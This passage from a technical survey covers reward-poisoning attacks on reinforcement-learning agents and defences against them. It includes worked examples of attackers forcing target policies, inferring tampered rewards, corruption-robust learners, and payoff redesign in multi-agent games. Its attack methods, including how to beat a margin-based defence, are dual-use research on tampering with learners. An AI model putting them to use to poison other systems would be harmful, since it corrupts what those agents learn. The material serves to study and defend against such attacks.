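| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test therefore predicted the results well in the learned versions. Its errors were mostly the kind that matters to a defender, because the learner adopted the target policy in 7 to 12 per cent of the versions that the test had classed as robust.

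The results are weaker evidence about the original tasks. If the same task can be vulnerable under one set of features and robust under another, the protection comes from the representation, and a different representation could remove it. The paper states that its guarantees may not hold for the original, often non-linear environments, although its conclusion claims accurate predictions there too. The equal numbers of vulnerable and robust versions also don't show which kind is more common.

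Some of the agreement is unsurprising because the attacker's strategy comes from the same programme as the prediction. If the programme finds no positive margin, that strategy has little chance of working. An independently designed attack would be a better test. The experiments included one, but the table does not break down success rates by attack. The plots also measure how close the learner came to the target policy by comparing the weights of two neural networks, but networks with different weights can behave alike.

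### When the attacker does not know the environment

The exact test assumes the attacker knows the true weights and transitions. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* proves a weaker, conditional result for an attacker who knows only the features.

The attacker must have a set of states that contains every starting state and that no action leaves. The learner must be a particular type of optimistic algorithm that builds a model of the environment, and its experience must be varied enough for accurate estimates. Early in training, the attacker must make the target policy best by a sufficient margin, and a later check on the estimates must also show a positive margin. The analysis also assumes outright that the attacker can compensate for the early changes to the target's rewards within a fixed budget, and that the learner's later regret stays within a stated bound despite the earlier tampering.

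If all of this holds, the total cost is, with high probability, at most of order

$$d^{3/2}\,H^{5/2}\,|S|\;T^{3/4},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner departs from the target policy in at most about *T*<sup>3/4</sup> episodes, if the other quantities stay fixed. For a million episodes, *T*<sup>3/4</sup> is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for √*T*, so the cost still grows more slowly than training but much faster than in Rangi and colleagues' result for unbounded rewards.

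An attacker's failure to find a margin from outside does not show that the environment is safe, because the attacker may have too little data, or a different set of states or a changing pattern of rewards might work. An owner who knows the environment can use the exact test to look for target policies that resist limited tampering.

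## Can an agent recover when its rewards have been tampered with?

Some environments resist attacks that make only small changes to the reward, even without a defence, but an agent cannot count on being in one. Suppose an attacker may already have changed the reward function the agent receives. The agent knows the transitions and sees this designed reward, but aims for a high score under the original. If the attacker could have made any change, the designed reward would carry no information about the original, so the agent could not defend itself.

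In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the reward, in Euclidean length, that puts the target policy ahead by a score margin of ε. An agent that knows this can work backwards from the designed reward to the rewards the attacker might have started with.

### What the attacker leaves behind

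The agent can identify the target policy because that policy is the best one under the designed reward. It can also calculate the performance gap between the target and each neighbour policy under that reward. A neighbour is called tight if its gap is exactly ε.

Each neighbour gives the attacker one linear constraint, which is a flat wall in the space of reward functions. The attacker starts outside the permitted region and moves to the nearest point in it. That point lies on one or more walls, and the shortest route to a wall is perpendicular to it. For a neighbour ν, the perpendicular direction is the difference between the occupancy measures of ν and the target policy. The original reward must therefore have the form

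$$\bar R=R+\sum_{\nu\ \text{tight}}\alpha_\nu\,\bigl(\mu^{\nu}-\mu^{\pi_\dagger}\bigr),\qquad \alpha_\nu\ge 0.$$

Conversely, the attacker would have produced the same designed reward *R* from any reward of this form. If no neighbour is tight, the sum is empty and the attacker changed nothing.

Suppose one state has two actions, with original rewards of 1 and 0. The attacker wants the agent to take the second action, with ε = 0.5. The smallest change moves each reward by 0.75, so the agent sees 0.25 and 0.75. The only neighbour is the policy that takes the first action, and it is tight. The agent can infer that the original rewards were 0.25 + α and 0.75 − α for some α ≥ 0. The true value of α is 0.75, but the agent can't determine this because it would see the same rewards if α were 0 or 100.

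### The defence

The agent cannot find α, but it can choose a policy that does well whatever α is. By the formula above, a policy's original score is

$$\rho^{\pi,\bar R}=\rho^{\pi,R}+\sum_{\nu\ \text{tight}}\alpha_\nu\,\Gamma_\nu(\pi),\qquad \Gamma_\nu(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\bigl(\mu^{\nu}(s,a)-\mu^{\pi_\dagger}(s,a)\bigr)\,\mu^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Γ<sub>ν</sub>(π) is positive if π spends its time more as the neighbour does than as the target policy does. If it is negative for any tight neighbour, a large enough α makes the original score as low as one likes. If it is never negative, the worst case is that every α is zero, and the original score is then the same as the designed one. The agent should therefore solve

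$$\max_{\pi}\ \rho^{\pi,R}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Gamma_\nu(\pi)\ge 0\quad\text{for every tight }\nu.$$

The score, Γ and the conditions that an occupancy measure must satisfy are all linear in the policy's occupancy measure, so the problem is a linear programme. Dividing each entry of the solution by the total for its state gives the policy's probability of taking that action in that state. A solution always exists, because a policy that disagrees with the target in every state shares no state-action pair with it and therefore meets every constraint.

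The policy's original score is therefore guaranteed to be at least its designed score. The agent can compute the designed score, so it has a lower bound on its real performance without seeing the original reward.

In the example, Γ is the probability of the first action minus the probability of the second. The second action has the higher designed reward, so the agent takes it as often as the constraint allows, which is half the time. The agent then earns ½(0.25 + α) + ½(0.75 − α) = 0.5 for any α.

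| Original rewards | α | Always take the second action | Mix evenly | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.75 (no tampering) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 and −2 | 2.75 | −2 | 0.5 | 3 |

The defence limits the damage if someone has tampered with the rewards, but leaves the agent 0.25 worse off if nobody has. It also gives the agent a reason to randomise, which no single reward can do, because the agent has to prepare for a set of possible rewards.

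The same rule applies in larger environments if actions do not affect the next state. In each state, the agent chooses with equal probability among the target action and all actions whose neighbour policy is tight. The journal version of the paper, published in 2023, gives an example with seven actions and a margin of 1. The attacker makes a target action worth 3 look better than two actions worth 10 and 9. After the attack, the target appears to be worth 8 and the other two 7 each, while the remaining four actions keep their original, lower rewards. The agent chooses equally among the first three and earns 22/3 on average, about 7.3, compared with 3 if it trusts the designed reward.

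### A four-state chain

Actions usually do affect the next state, as in Rakhsha and colleagues' chain. The original rewards are −2.5 in the first state, 0.5 in each of the two middle states and −0.5 in the last, so the best policy moves back and forth between the middle states. The target policy, again to go right everywhere, takes the agent to the last state and keeps it there. The margin is 0.1 and γ is 0.99.

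The attack lowers the two rewards that the best policy relies on, for going right in the second state (from 0.5 to 0.13) and left in the third (from 0.5 to 0.07). It raises the reward for going right to 0.61 in the third state and 0.19 in the fourth. The only tight neighbour is the policy that goes left in the third state. In that state, the defence sends the agent left 94 per cent of the time and right otherwise. It follows the target policy everywhere else.

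| Policy | Original score | Designed score |
|---|---|---|
| Best under the original reward | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Target policy (no defence) | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Defence | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The defence recovers 0.45 of the 0.76 that the agent would otherwise lose to the attack. The defence's two scores are equal because the constraint is binding. If the agent went right any more often, the designed score would rise but Γ would become negative.

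(The caption of the original figure swaps the target policy's two scores. The table in the same figure has them the right way round, as the rewards confirm. An agent that always goes right spends about 80 per cent of its time in the last state, where it originally earned −0.5.)

### How much of the loss remains

A floor under the score does not tell the agent how far it is from the best policy. For that, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic compare the defence with the target policy. Let *L*(π) be the amount by which π falls short of the best policy under the original reward, and let *d* be the amount by which the defence π<sub>D</sub> falls short of the target policy under the designed one. Then

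$$L(\pi_D)\ \le\ \max\bigl\{\,d,\ \ \kappa\,[L(\pi_\dagger)+\varepsilon]+d-\varepsilon\,\bigr\},$$

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the occupancy measures. If actions do not affect the next state, κ is at most ½. In the two-action example, *L*(π<sub>†</sub>) is 1, *d* is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 and κ is ½, so the bound is ½ × 1.5 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.5. That is exactly what the defence loses.

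No defence can guarantee to prevent more than about half of a large loss in every environment. Consider an environment with 101 actions, where the target action has a designed reward of ε and the rest have 0. Any of the other 100 could be the one whose reward the attacker lowered, and whatever the agent does, it takes at least one of them no more than 1 per cent of the time. If that action's original reward was a large amount η and the target's was −η + ε, an undefended agent loses almost 2η, and a defended agent still loses at least 0.99η.

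The bound requires Γ<sub>ν</sub>(π<sub>D</sub>) to be at least Γ<sub>ν</sub>(π<sub>†</sub>) for every tight neighbour. In other words, moving the original reward further from the designed one, in any direction the agent considers possible, must never raise the target policy's score by more than it raises the defence's. If the condition fails in one direction and the original reward lies far enough that way, the defence scores worse than the target policy, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. The defence's guaranteed minimum score still holds, because the target policy's score is also high in that case.

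With only one tight neighbour, the condition always holds. Either the target policy already satisfies the constraint and is therefore the defence, or its Γ is negative while the defence's is not. The condition can fail only when there are several tight neighbours that pull in different directions.

There is also a test that does not require solving the programme first. Let β be the largest change in any state's share of time when the agent departs from the target policy in one state, and μ<sub>min</sub> the smallest share that any policy spends in any state. The condition holds if β is at most μ<sub>min</sub>², and then

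$$\kappa\ \le\ \frac{1+2x}{2+x},\qquad x=\frac{\beta}{\mu_{\min}^2}.$$

This test is very strict. In the chain, going left in the third state cuts the time spent in the last state from about 80 per cent to about 25 per cent, so β is at least 0.5. The smallest share of time is about 0.03, and its square is about 0.001, so the chain fails the test by a factor of several hundred. It still satisfies the condition itself, because only one neighbour is tight. The main text of the 2023 version omits these bounds and lists the comparison with the best policy as future work.

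### Guessing the margin

So far the agent has known the attacker's margin ε. If it does not, it can choose a value ε<sub>D</sub> that it thinks ε will not exceed, and plan for every margin up to ε<sub>D</sub>.

The agent does not have to guess the attacker's margin accurately. If the attacker changed anything, at least one neighbour's gap under the designed reward equals that margin and none is smaller, so the agent can find the margin by measuring the smallest gap. It uses its guess, ε<sub>D</sub>, only to decide whether to suspect an attack. If the smallest gap is at most ε<sub>D</sub>, the agent uses the defence with that gap as the margin. If the smallest gap is larger, it trusts the designed reward.

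In the two-action example, the observed rewards are 0.25 and 0.75, so the gap is 0.5. An agent that guesses a margin of 0.4 trusts these rewards, takes the second action and earns nothing. If it guesses 0.5, 0.6 or 100, it chooses each action with equal probability and earns 0.5 on average, just as it would if it knew the margin. But it would do the same if the observed rewards were genuine, and would then earn 0.25 less than by always taking the second action.

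A low guess leaves the agent unprotected, while a high one makes it distrust rewards that have not been tampered with. When actions do not affect the next state, the loss from distrusting an untampered reward is at most |S| × ε<sub>D</sub>. An agent with no upper limit on its guess distrusts every reward it receives, because every reward with a single best policy has some smallest gap between that policy and the others.

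The defence ignores whether several gaps are exactly the same size, which might be useful evidence. Equal gaps would be a coincidence under most untampered rewards, but an attack that has to beat several alternatives routinely produces them. This evidence would be inconclusive in a symmetric grid with round-number rewards, where ties are common without an attack, and unavailable in the two-action example, which has only one gap. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic suggest giving the agent prior beliefs about the original reward so that it can rule out implausible candidates, but they do not develop this idea.

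### Navigation, a grid world and noisy rewards

They tested the defence in Rakhsha and colleagues' nine-state navigation task and in an 18-state version of Ma and colleagues' grid world. In the grid world, they made each action fail 10 per cent of the time so that every policy would visit every state. Under the original rewards, the target policy scores −0.26 in navigation and the best policy scores 0.45. In the grid world, the scores are −1.75 and −0.70. They varied both the attacker's margin and the agent's guess of it from 0.1 to 0.9. Whenever the guess was at least as high as the margin, the defence scored well above the target policy.

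The defence depends on recognising gaps of exactly ε, so noise is a threat. Random noise was added to the original reward before the attacker saw it in one test, and to the designed reward after the attack in another. The attacker's margin was 0.1, the agent's guess had no upper limit, and each result was an average over 100 runs.

Noise added before the attack did less harm than noise added after it, because the attacker still stopped exactly at the margin for the noisy reward. Noise added after the attack spread the gaps out, so the agent missed some of the tight neighbours. By default, the agent counted a gap as tight if it was within 0.0001 of the smallest. Widening this tolerance to 0.1 helped with noise but could lower the score without it, because the agent then counted neighbours as tight that the attacker had not needed to overcome. The defended agent still consistently outperformed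 the undefended one in both tests.

An agent that estimates its rewards from a limited number of samples is in the second situation, because sampling error comes after the tampering. It would need a way to set the tolerance, and the paper doesn't give one.

The computation is fast in small environments. On a 100-state chain, the attack took 0.13 seconds to compute and the defence took 1.83 seconds. In the worst case, the running time grows with the fourth power of the number of states, and the method needs a separate entry for every state and action. These papers include no tests with function approximation.

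### When the attacker does something else

What the agent can infer from the designed reward depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. The 2023 version analyses the case where the agent does not know which measure the attacker uses. Its results cover *p*-norms, a family of measures that includes the sum of the absolute changes (*p* = 1) and the Euclidean length (*p* = 2), with the largest single change as the limiting case.

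| What the agent knows about the attacker's measure | Is there a guaranteed score? | How hard is the best defence to compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Not applicable |
| It is the largest single change | Not for some designed rewards | NP-hard |
| It is a *p*-norm with finite *p*, but not which | Yes | NP-hard |
| It is the Euclidean length | Yes | Efficient |
| It is the sum of the changes | Yes | Efficient |

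An attacker who cares only about the largest single change can alter every other reward by the same amount without increasing the measured size of the attack, which may destroy information the agent needs. With any finite *p*, every altered reward adds to that size. The agent can then fall back on a policy that never takes the target policy's action. Such a policy scores at least as high under the original rewards as under the altered ones, because an attacker who wants to save effort never raises the reward of an action it is trying to discourage.

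In the two-action example, the fallback is to take the first action every time. It guarantees only 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the even mix, but here it would earn 1. If the rewards were genuine, it would earn 0.25 instead of 0.75.

An attacker who knows about the defence can also choose its margin to defeat it. Suppose the agent trusts any gap above 0.5. If the attacker in the example uses a margin of 0.51, the agent sees rewards of 0.245 and 0.755 and takes the second action every time. This defeats the defence completely, yet it increases the Euclidean length of the change by less than 1 per cent, from 1.061 to 1.068. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic acknowledge that a strategic attacker can succeed with a large enough margin, and they leave open how the two sides should choose.

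Setting no limit on the guess closes that route, but the attacker can still mislead the agent by making a change that is not the smallest possible. Add a third action to the example, originally worth 0, and suppose the agent sees rewards of 0.2, 0.75 and 0.25. Only the third action is exactly 0.5 behind the second, so the agent mixes those two and believes that it will earn at least 0.5, but both were originally worth 0. The length of this change is about 1.12, which is 6 per cent longer than the smallest attack. The guarantee fails because it assumes that the attacker makes the smallest change, and the agent cannot tell from the designed reward that this assumption is false.

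An agent using this defence would also partly undo protective reward design. A designer who makes the smallest change needed to keep the agent away from a forbidden action alters the rewards in the same way as an attacker, so the agent cannot tell the two apart.

### Attack and defence as a game

Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, study an attacker and a defender who can both adapt. Each of *T* rounds has a new original reward. The attacker sees it, picks a margin and changes the reward by any amount. The defender sees only the changed reward, guesses the margin and computes a policy as above. Afterwards, the attacker observes the policy and how the defender chose its guess, while the defender learns the policy's score under the original reward.

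The agent in the earlier sections can't improve its guess because it never learns how well it really did. With that last piece of feedback, it can treat each possible guess as a slot machine and use Exp3, a standard algorithm for choosing between machines whose payouts an opponent controls. Its total score then falls behind that of the best fixed guess by an amount that grows like √*T*. Nika and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee slower growth if the original rewards can follow any pattern, even if the defender sees each original reward and the attacker's strategy after the round.

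If the original rewards are independent draws from one distribution, that extra information helps. A second algorithm's loss grows like log *T* against an attacker that never changes its margin, and at a rate between *T*<sup>1/4</sup> and *T*<sup>1/3</sup> against attackers that learn in certain standard ways. A defender's loss can grow in proportion to *T* if it ignores the designed reward and learns only from past rounds, or if it uses the designed reward without knowing which kind of attack produced it.

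In the navigation task, both players chose from 20 values between 0 and 0.95. Over 10,000 rounds, the Exp3 defender soon almost stopped falling behind, while an undefended agent and one that always guessed 0.5 kept falling behind at a steady rate. A defender that tried to learn the best of the 512 policies directly, without using the designed reward, began to improve only very late.

Nika and colleagues treat the guess as the exact margin, so guessing too high also lowers the score. But if the attacker always makes the smallest change, the agent could read the margin from the smallest gap. The game is therefore more interesting as a method for attacks whose settings the agent cannot infer this way than as a solution to this one. Its benchmark, the best fixed guess, is also modest because it may still lead to a much lower score than the best policy.

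They study a game in which the attacker and defender choose at the same time, and leave open the case where the defender commits first and the attacker responds (a Stackelberg game). *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this order for a wider range of attacks. It proves that even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to find in general if the attacker can falsify what the agent observes. If the attacker cannot, there is an efficient way to compute the best defence among those that depend only on the current state.

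### Tolerating arbitrary corruption

Corruption-robust reinforcement learning assumes a limit on how much an attacker changes, but nothing about the attacker's goal. The agent learns over *T* episodes while the attacker may change rewards and transitions in any way, and *C* is the total amount of corruption. The aim is to keep regret, measured against the original environment, small whenever *C* is small.

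*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) began this line of work for tasks with several steps. Many standard learners are optimistic, in that they try whatever might still turn out to be best, and corrupted data can mislead them for a long time. The 2019 method combines this with action elimination, which drops actions once the evidence against them is strong enough. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, obtained the first bounds in which corruption adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. Later that year, Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, achieved regret of order

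$$\min\Bigl\{\frac1\Delta,\ \sqrt T\Bigr\}+C$$

without the agent having to know *C*, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the environment. Δ is the gap between the best and second-best policies, so a wide score margin in the original reward makes learning faster.

For linear environments, Wei and colleagues have one algorithm with a regret bound of the additive form √*T* + *C*, but it is not computationally efficient. Their efficient algorithm has regret of order √((1 + *C*)*T*), which can be much larger. For a million episodes and *C* = 1,000, the first expression is 2,000 and the second is about 32,000.

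These bounds seem to contradict the attacks on learning agents in which the total change grew only like √*T* and the agent still ended up with the target policy. The explanation must lie in how *C* is counted. In the two-state world, the attacker lowered the reward for staying by a total of only 2,000 over a million steps, yet the agent missed almost a million in original reward. A regret bound of √*T* + *C* can hold here only if *C* also counts the changes the attacker was ready to make but didn't on the other 999,000 steps. That brings *C* to 2 million, which makes the bound true but too large to be useful.

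Corruption-robust learners therefore protect against an adversary who interferes in a small share of episodes. They do not help if an attacker has rewritten the whole reward function, because the total corruption *C* then grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The defence that assumes the attacker made the smallest change that achieves their aim can handle tampering of any size, but it fails if the attacker has a different aim from the one it assumes or changes the rewards more than necessary.

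An agent that does not know the amount of corruption, *C*, may again have to guess. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) studies agents that learn a model of the environment. It proves that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm's regret can depend less on corruption than that of the algorithm it proposes. If *C* is unknown, the agent sets a tolerance in advance, and the guarantee holds only while corruption stays below it. Here too, a higher tolerance weakens the regret guarantee even if no one attacks.

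*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses differential privacy to protect agents that learn from a fixed set of records. Differential privacy adds randomness to training so that no single record can affect the result very much. It was designed to keep individual records confidential, but it also limits what an attacker can achieve by altering a few of them. The method certifies both the agent's action in each state and its expected total reward, in discrete and continuous environments. It requires no knowledge of the attacker's target policy or margin, but its guarantees weaken as the attacker alters more of the data.

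## How does the problem change when several agents are learning?

When several agents share an environment, each agent's reward depends on what the others do. A designer who wants a particular joint policy, with one policy for each agent, must give every agent a reason to follow its part. How strong that reason must be depends on whether each agent can rely on the others to follow theirs.

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep to theirs. An action is strictly dominant if it beats every alternative whatever the others do. Each idea has its own margin. Write *z<sub>i</sub>* for agent *i*'s target action, *z*<sub>−*i*</sub> for the target actions of the others, and *u<sub>i</sub>* for agent *i*'s payoff. Then for every agent *i* and every other action *a<sub>i</sub>*,

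$$\begin{aligned}
\text{equilibrium margin:}\quad & u_i(z_i,z_{-i})\ \ge\ u_i(a_i,z_{-i})+\varepsilon,\\
\text{dominance margin:}\quad & u_i(z_i,a_{-i})\ \ge\ u_i(a_i,a_{-i})+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }a_{-i}.
\end{aligned}$$

With an equilibrium margin, an agent loses at least ε by deviating from its chosen policy if the others follow theirs, while with a dominance margin it loses at least ε whatever the others do. In games with several states, the payoffs are Q-values.

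### Promises that nobody collects

In *K-Implementation* (2011, first published in 2004), Monderer and Tennenholtz consider an outside party who can promise payments but cannot change the rules of a game or fine anyone. In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider, and a provider runs at half speed if both choose it. Agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
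|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the party wants agent 1 on the fast provider and agent 2 on the slow one. This is already an equilibrium with a margin of 1, because agent 1 would lose 4 by switching and agent 2 would lose 1. But the reverse arrangement is also an equilibrium, and agents that expect different arrangements may end up sharing a provider.

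The party therefore promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow.

| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Now fast is better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, and slow is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does. They choose different providers, so the party pays nothing.

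Promises of 2 and 5 would also give a dominance margin of 1, and they are safer. With promises of 10, the agents could agree to share the fast provider, collect 16 between them instead of 10, and split the gain. With the smaller promises, they never earn more than 9 in total by sharing a provider. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention collusion as an open problem, along with the risk that an agent malfunctions and the party has to pay after all.

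When agent 1 uses the fast provider, agent 2 prefers the slow one by only 1, and promises about other outcomes cannot change that margin. To raise it to 2, the party would have to pay agent 2 an extra 1 every time.

In general, Monderer and Tennenholtz show that the price of making an outcome *z* dominant is

$$k(z)=\sum_i\ \max_{a_i}\bigl[u_i(a_i,z_{-i})-u_i(z)\bigr],$$

which is the total that the agents could gain by deviating one at a time. Putting both agents on the fast provider costs 2, and putting both on the slow one costs 8. An outcome has a price of zero exactly when it is an equilibrium. (Their definition of dominance allows some ties. With a strict margin of ε, the first price would be 2 + 2ε.)

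In some equilibria, the agents randomise. The original game, for example, has an equilibrium in which each agent picks the fast provider 80 per cent of the time. The party can make this equilibrium dominant for free too, by drawing a private recommendation for each agent and promising a large payment to any agent that obeys when the other does not.

All this requires the agents to trust the promises and the party to see what they do. If payoffs depend on something only the agents know, there may be no promises that work, however large the payments. In one of the paper's examples, the party must promise an agent at least 7 more for the first action than for the second in one situation, but at least 1 more for the second than for the first in another. The party cannot tell the situations apart, so no promise works in both. It is also NP-hard to decide whether a given budget is enough to keep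 the agents within a set of acceptable outcomes, even with two agents.

### Agents that learn the game as they play

*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) applies the same idea to agents that do not know the payoffs. The agents play a game for *T* rounds, each using a no-regret algorithm and seeing only its own losses. A designer can change the losses before every round, but is penalised only for changing the losses for the outcome that occurs.

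The designer keeps the losses for the target outcome unchanged and modifies the others so that each agent's target action is strictly dominant. As with a single learner, the number of rounds in which the agents miss the target and the designer's total cost then grow no faster than the agents' regret. Making the target outcome an equilibrium by a margin would not guarantee this, because an agent might gain by deviating while the others are still learning.

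In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each choose whether to stay silent or confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed. The designer here is a mafia boss who wants both to stay silent. The table shows one prisoner's losses before and after the redesign.

| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 2 → 2 | 5 → 1.5 |
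| **Confess** | 1 → 2.5 | 4 → 4 |

Staying silent is now better by at least 0.5. In simulations, the average cost per round fell from 0.71 over 10,000 rounds to 0.03 over 10 million. Ma and colleagues tested three other games. In the volunteer's dilemma, the designer wants all three players to volunteer, though each would rather someone else did. In the tragedy of the commons, the designer wants two farmers to graze 10 sheep each instead of 12. In rock-paper-scissors, the designer wants one player to always play rock and the other to always play paper. The table shows how often the agents played the target outcome, averaged over five runs.

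| Game | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 60% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Tragedy of the commons | 41% | 77% | 92% | 98% |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 34% | 60% | 76% | 88% |

Rock-paper-scissors is harder because the target actions make the player of rock lose every time. That is already the worst result the game allows, so the designer cannot make the alternatives any worse. Instead, the designer starts with a changed game in which the target actions are dominant, then gradually moves towards one in which every outcome gives the same losses as the target actions. The margin falls from 0.5 in the first round to about 0.13 after 1,000 rounds and 0.02 after 10 million. This is slow enough that the total penalty for deviating grows faster than the agents' regret, but the designer has to know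 how fast that regret grows. If the regret is of order √*T*, the best guarantee is of order *T*<sup>3/4</sup> for both the cost and the number of rounds in which the agents don't play the target actions.

This works because the designer can create a tie without changing the target's own losses, and a vanishing change is enough to break it. In Rangi and colleagues' example with the hall and two rooms, the target action was still 0.3 behind after every free change, so a vanishing change would not have closed the gap.

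Fractional losses would look strange in rock-paper-scissors, so another version uses only wins and losses, drawn at random so that they average to the fractional values. It performed almost as well, reaching the target in 88 per cent of 10 million rounds.

### Poisoning a shared set of records

When an attacker tampers with recorded data, every changed record counts towards the size of the attack, including records of outcomes that will never occur again. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn from a shared set of past episodes, where each agent sees everyone's actions but only its own rewards. The attacker minimises the total change to the rewards while ensuring that, in every state and at every step, each agent's target action has a Q-value at least ε higher than any alternative, whatever the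 other agents do.

Suppose the records contain each outcome of the provider game once. To make "agent 1 fast, agent 2 slow" dominant by 1, the attacker has to raise agent 1's payoff by 2 when both choose fast, and agent 2's payoff by 5 when both choose slow. The total change is 7, although the party making promises paid nothing. With 100 copies of each record, the total change is 700.

The attacker assumes only that agents never choose a dominated action, so it does not need to know their learning algorithms. Careful learners also allow for sampling error. The attacker therefore requires the lowest plausible Q-value of each target action to exceed the highest plausible Q-value of every alternative by ε. The problem is still a linear programme. If rewards must lie between −*b* and *b* and episodes have *H* steps, a solution exists whenever

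$$\varepsilon\ \le\ 2b-(H+1)\,w$$

for every reward estimate, where *w* is the estimate's margin of error. With *b* = 1, nine steps and ε = 0.5, no estimate may be uncertain by more than 0.15. Every joint action must also appear in the records for every state and step. If one is missing, there are learners that no attack can control.

Attacking each agent separately can waste effort. In one of the paper's examples, the target action is already dominant for both agents:

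| | Agent 2: first action | Agent 2: second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: first action** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent 1: second action** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose two agents each choose between two actions. If the other agent takes the first action, an agent earns 3 from the first action and 2 from the second. If the other agent takes the second action, it earns 1 from the first and 0 from the second. The first action is therefore always better by 1. But suppose that, for each action an agent took, the other agent chose differently in nine out of ten records. The first action then earned 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 on average, and the second earned 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. An attacker who wanted both agents to take the first action, and treated them as separate learners, would change the rewards to reverse this difference. Agents that take each other's actions into account would choose the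 first action without any change to the rewards.

The number of agents has a much larger effect on the cost. A dominance margin has to hold for every combination of the others' actions. With ten agents and two actions each, that is 512 combinations per agent, or 5,120 gaps in each state at each step, compared with ten for an equilibrium margin. Wu and colleagues construct cases in which the attacker has to close all of these gaps, so the cost grows exponentially with the number of agents. They attribute this to assuming so little about the learners. In 2022 they knew of no defence designed for this setting.

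### When the target joint policy is random

A designer may want players to randomise, for instance to make a game more varied or spread traffic over several roads. No reward can make a stochastic policy the only optimal one for a single agent, but in a game, stochastic policies can form the only equilibrium. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action a third of the time, because an opponent could exploit any other mix.

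In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest change to a game's payoffs that makes a chosen joint policy its only equilibrium. The game has two players and is zero-sum, so one player wins what the other loses. The designer can also specify a range for the game's value, which is player 1's expected payoff at equilibrium and is zero in a fair game.

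For a game with one state and one step, let *R* be the table of player 1's payoffs, *p* and *q* the two players' action probabilities, and *v* the value. The margin conditions are

$$\begin{aligned}
(Rq)_i&=v\ \text{ for actions player 1 uses},&\quad (Rq)_i&\le v-\varepsilon\ \text{ for the rest},\\
(p^{\top}R)_j&=v\ \text{ for actions player 2 uses},&\quad (p^{\top}R)_j&\ge v+\varepsilon\ \text{ for the rest}.
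\end{aligned}$$

When a player's target policy mixes several actions, the margin protects only against actions outside that mixture. The player loses nothing by changing the probabilities within the mixture, as long as the opponent follows its own target policy. If one of the mixed actions had a higher expected reward than another, the player would have no reason to mix them.

These conditions do not make the equilibrium unique. For example, they hold when all payoffs are zero and the target uses every action, but every joint policy is then an equilibrium. Wu and colleagues also require a matrix built from the payoffs for the permitted actions to be invertible, so that only one pair of mixtures satisfies the conditions.

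Rewards can make a joint policy the unique equilibrium only if both players use the same number of actions. Suppose player 1 mixes three actions and player 2 mixes two. Player 1's three probabilities must add up to 1 and make player 2's two actions equally good. These are two equations in three unknowns, so player 1 can shift its probabilities slightly and still be in equilibrium. In games with several states, the players must use the same number of actions as each other in every state at every step. If payoffs must lie between −*b* and *b*, the permitted range for the game's value must also include a number strictly between −*Hb* and *Hb*, where *H* is the number of steps. Together, these conditions are necessary and sufficient. A deterministic joint policy always meets the condition on the number of actions, since each player uses one action.

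The invertibility requirement is not convex, so the algorithm first solves the problem without it, as a convex programme. It then adds a tiny random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game whose only equilibrium is the target. With probability 1, the resulting game also has the target as its only equilibrium, and its objective value approaches the minimum as the margins shrink.

In a simplified version of Morra, a finger-guessing game, player 1 loses 1/12 per round on average. The algorithm made the game fair without changing the equilibrium by altering three of the four payoffs, for a total change of about 0.327. Adding 1/12 to every payoff would also do this, with a total change of 0.333. The method was more useful for a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors in which the players should choose two of the actions three times as often as the others. Changing two payoffs by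 2 each made all five actions equally likely, which was half the total change needed to replace the game with a known one that has this property. The solver took about 10 seconds on a laptop for a game with 512 actions per player.

If the designer pays only when an outcome occurs, a deterministic target can again cost the designer nothing, because the promised payments are never claimed. But the players must know the exact payoffs. Learners who estimate payoffs from data consider many games possible, and those games do not generally share an equilibrium in which players randomise. This is why Wu and colleagues could not directly extend their earlier attack on recorded data.

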